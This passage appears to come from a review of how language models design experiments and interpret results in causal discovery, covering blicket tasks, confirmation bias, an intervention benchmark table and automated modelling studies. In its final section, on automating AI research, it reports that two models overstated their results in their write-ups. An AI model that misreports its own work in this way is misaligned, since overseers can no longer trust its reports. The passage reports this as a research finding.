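1. Ask the language model for possible explanations of how the machine works, and discard duplicates.
2. Treat all the remaining explanations as equally likely.
3. Ask the model for a test that would eliminate as many of them as possible.
4. Update the list with the result, and repeat.

On a machine with eight objects, which allows 512 hypotheses, agents that started with more hypotheses explored better and answered more questions correctly. With enough starting hypotheses, the gap between the two rules disappeared. The procedure changes both how the model chooses tests and how it tracks results, so this experiment does not show which change mattered more.

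Another fault in choosing tests is confirmation bias, a preference for tests that fit one's current guess. Suppose a learner has seen A and B light the machine together and believes it needs both. If the learner adds C and then D, the machine will light again. These tests eliminate nothing, because any hypothesis under which A and B are enough predicts the same result, though the learner may take them as support. Testing A alone could prove the guess wrong.

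*Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures confirmation bias by having models alternate between guesses and tests for 45 turns, then comparing the number of tests that went with the current guess to the number that went against it. Models with less of this bias were better at finding the answer. The paper also describes prompts that encourage models to look for contrary evidence. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark on which, among smaller language models, performance on blicket tasks improved with model size, but the models remained far from revising their hypotheses flexibly.

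### When interventions did not help

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tested language models on systems noisier than a blicket detector, which gives a clear answer every time. Each system had four to seven variables with linear effects and no hidden confounders. A model received 15 to 50 observations and could make a small number of interventions. In each one, it set one variable and saw 10 to 25 new samples. It then submitted a causal graph. The table gives the F1 score for the submitted arrows.

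| Method | Without interventions | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, raw data | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with statistical tools | 15.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.4, raw data | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4, with statistical tools | 13.3% | 18.8% |

Graphs drawn at random scored 23.6%. This is high because the true graphs have many links, so a random arrow is often right.

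The PC algorithm scored low without interventions partly because it leaves a link undirected when observational data fit both directions, and the benchmark gives no credit for undirected links. When the algorithm could intervene, adding a simple rule more than tripled its score. The rule picked the variable with the most undirected links, raised its value, and marked the neighbours that changed as effects and those that didn't as causes.

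When Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked from raw data, it did no better with interventions than without them. It found links fairly well, scoring 56.3% when direction did not count and 31.7% when it did. These scores suggest that it got the direction right for only slightly more than half of the links it correctly identified, which is close to chance, even though interventions can reveal direction.

The fall from 36.1% to 31.7% is weak evidence that interventions hurt performance, since the benchmark has only eight systems at each of six levels of difficulty. At the two levels where Deb and colleagues highlight a fall, the difference was not statistically significant. When given statistical tools, both models scored higher if they could also intervene. But even with interventions, they scored lower with the tools than with raw data, because they spent more time on statistical tests, intervened less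 and submitted fewer arrows.

Comparing a model with and without interventions does not separate how well it chooses tests from how well it uses their results. A third condition, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the results of the PC algorithm's interventions, would have shown which of the two went wrong. Both language models are also older than the ones that did best on CausalDS, such as GPT-6 Astra, so the scores do not show what the leading models can do.

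### Changing only who chooses

Cooper and Velasquez used the same learner throughout and varied the method for choosing interventions. Their learner already knows the causal graph of a simulated system and has to estimate the equations. In one version, a small language model proposes each intervention, and training rewards it for proposals that improve the learner's estimates. In the others, a program chooses interventions at random, intervenes on each variable in turn, or follows another fixed rule.

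With 30 variables and equal budgets, the learner's total error was 1.95 when the language model chose the tests and about 5.80 when a program chose at random or took the variables in turn. The language model had learned to concentrate on variables that share an effect. This makes sense because the learner can separate the contributions of two causes only if the causes do not always vary together.

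This design isolates the effect of better data, but the comparison is too favourable to the language model. At each step the model proposes four interventions, and the program tries all four in the simulated system before officially carrying out the most useful one. A laboratory would have to run all four experiments to see their results. Part of the gap therefore comes from the extra trials.

The learner never chooses anything, so it would reach the same estimates from a recording of these interventions and their results.

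Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in a way that separated how well it chooses experiments from how well it uses the results. Luna had to predict the speed of chemical reactions, the blood sugar of simulated diabetes patients and the activity of simulated neurons. In one condition, Luna chose the experiments and predicted new outcomes directly from the results. In another, it predicted them from experiments that Murphy's program had chosen. The difference between these conditions isolates the effect of better data.

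The program keeps a list of candidate equations and chooses experiments on which they disagree. Luna's only role is to suggest new equations when the existing ones fit badly. Across the three tasks, the program predicted more accurately than Luna, even when Luna had the program's experimental records. Better data therefore cannot explain the whole advantage, since the program also made better use of the same records. However, it had chosen the experiments to suit its own candidates and used a lot of numerical fitting that Luna did not.

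The neuron task gives a clearer example because Murphy compared four versions of the program on the same set of experiments and candidate models. In one simulated neuron, a version that allowed for random variation had an error of 0.38 after ten experiments, while a version that treated the neuron as fully predictable had an error of 7.41. The first version did better because it had a more suitable way of interpreting the shared data, not because of who chose the tests.

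The yoked adults in Samiei and colleagues' study were at a disadvantage because someone else had chosen what they watched. Designers can help a passively learning program use its data better by giving it better equations or better statistics, so it may be able to make up for some of what it loses by not choosing its own tests.

### Experiments in AI research

Researchers are not given a list of variables or a budget that is certain to be enough. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models under such conditions in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

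Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Their training data already included the human method, so their improvement may reflect that exposure more than how well they experimented.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the work. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They completed all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results, so being free to run experiments was not enough. Neither study compared these agents with others that were given a human researcher's experiments, so the failures could have come from choosing poor tests, using the results poorly, or both.
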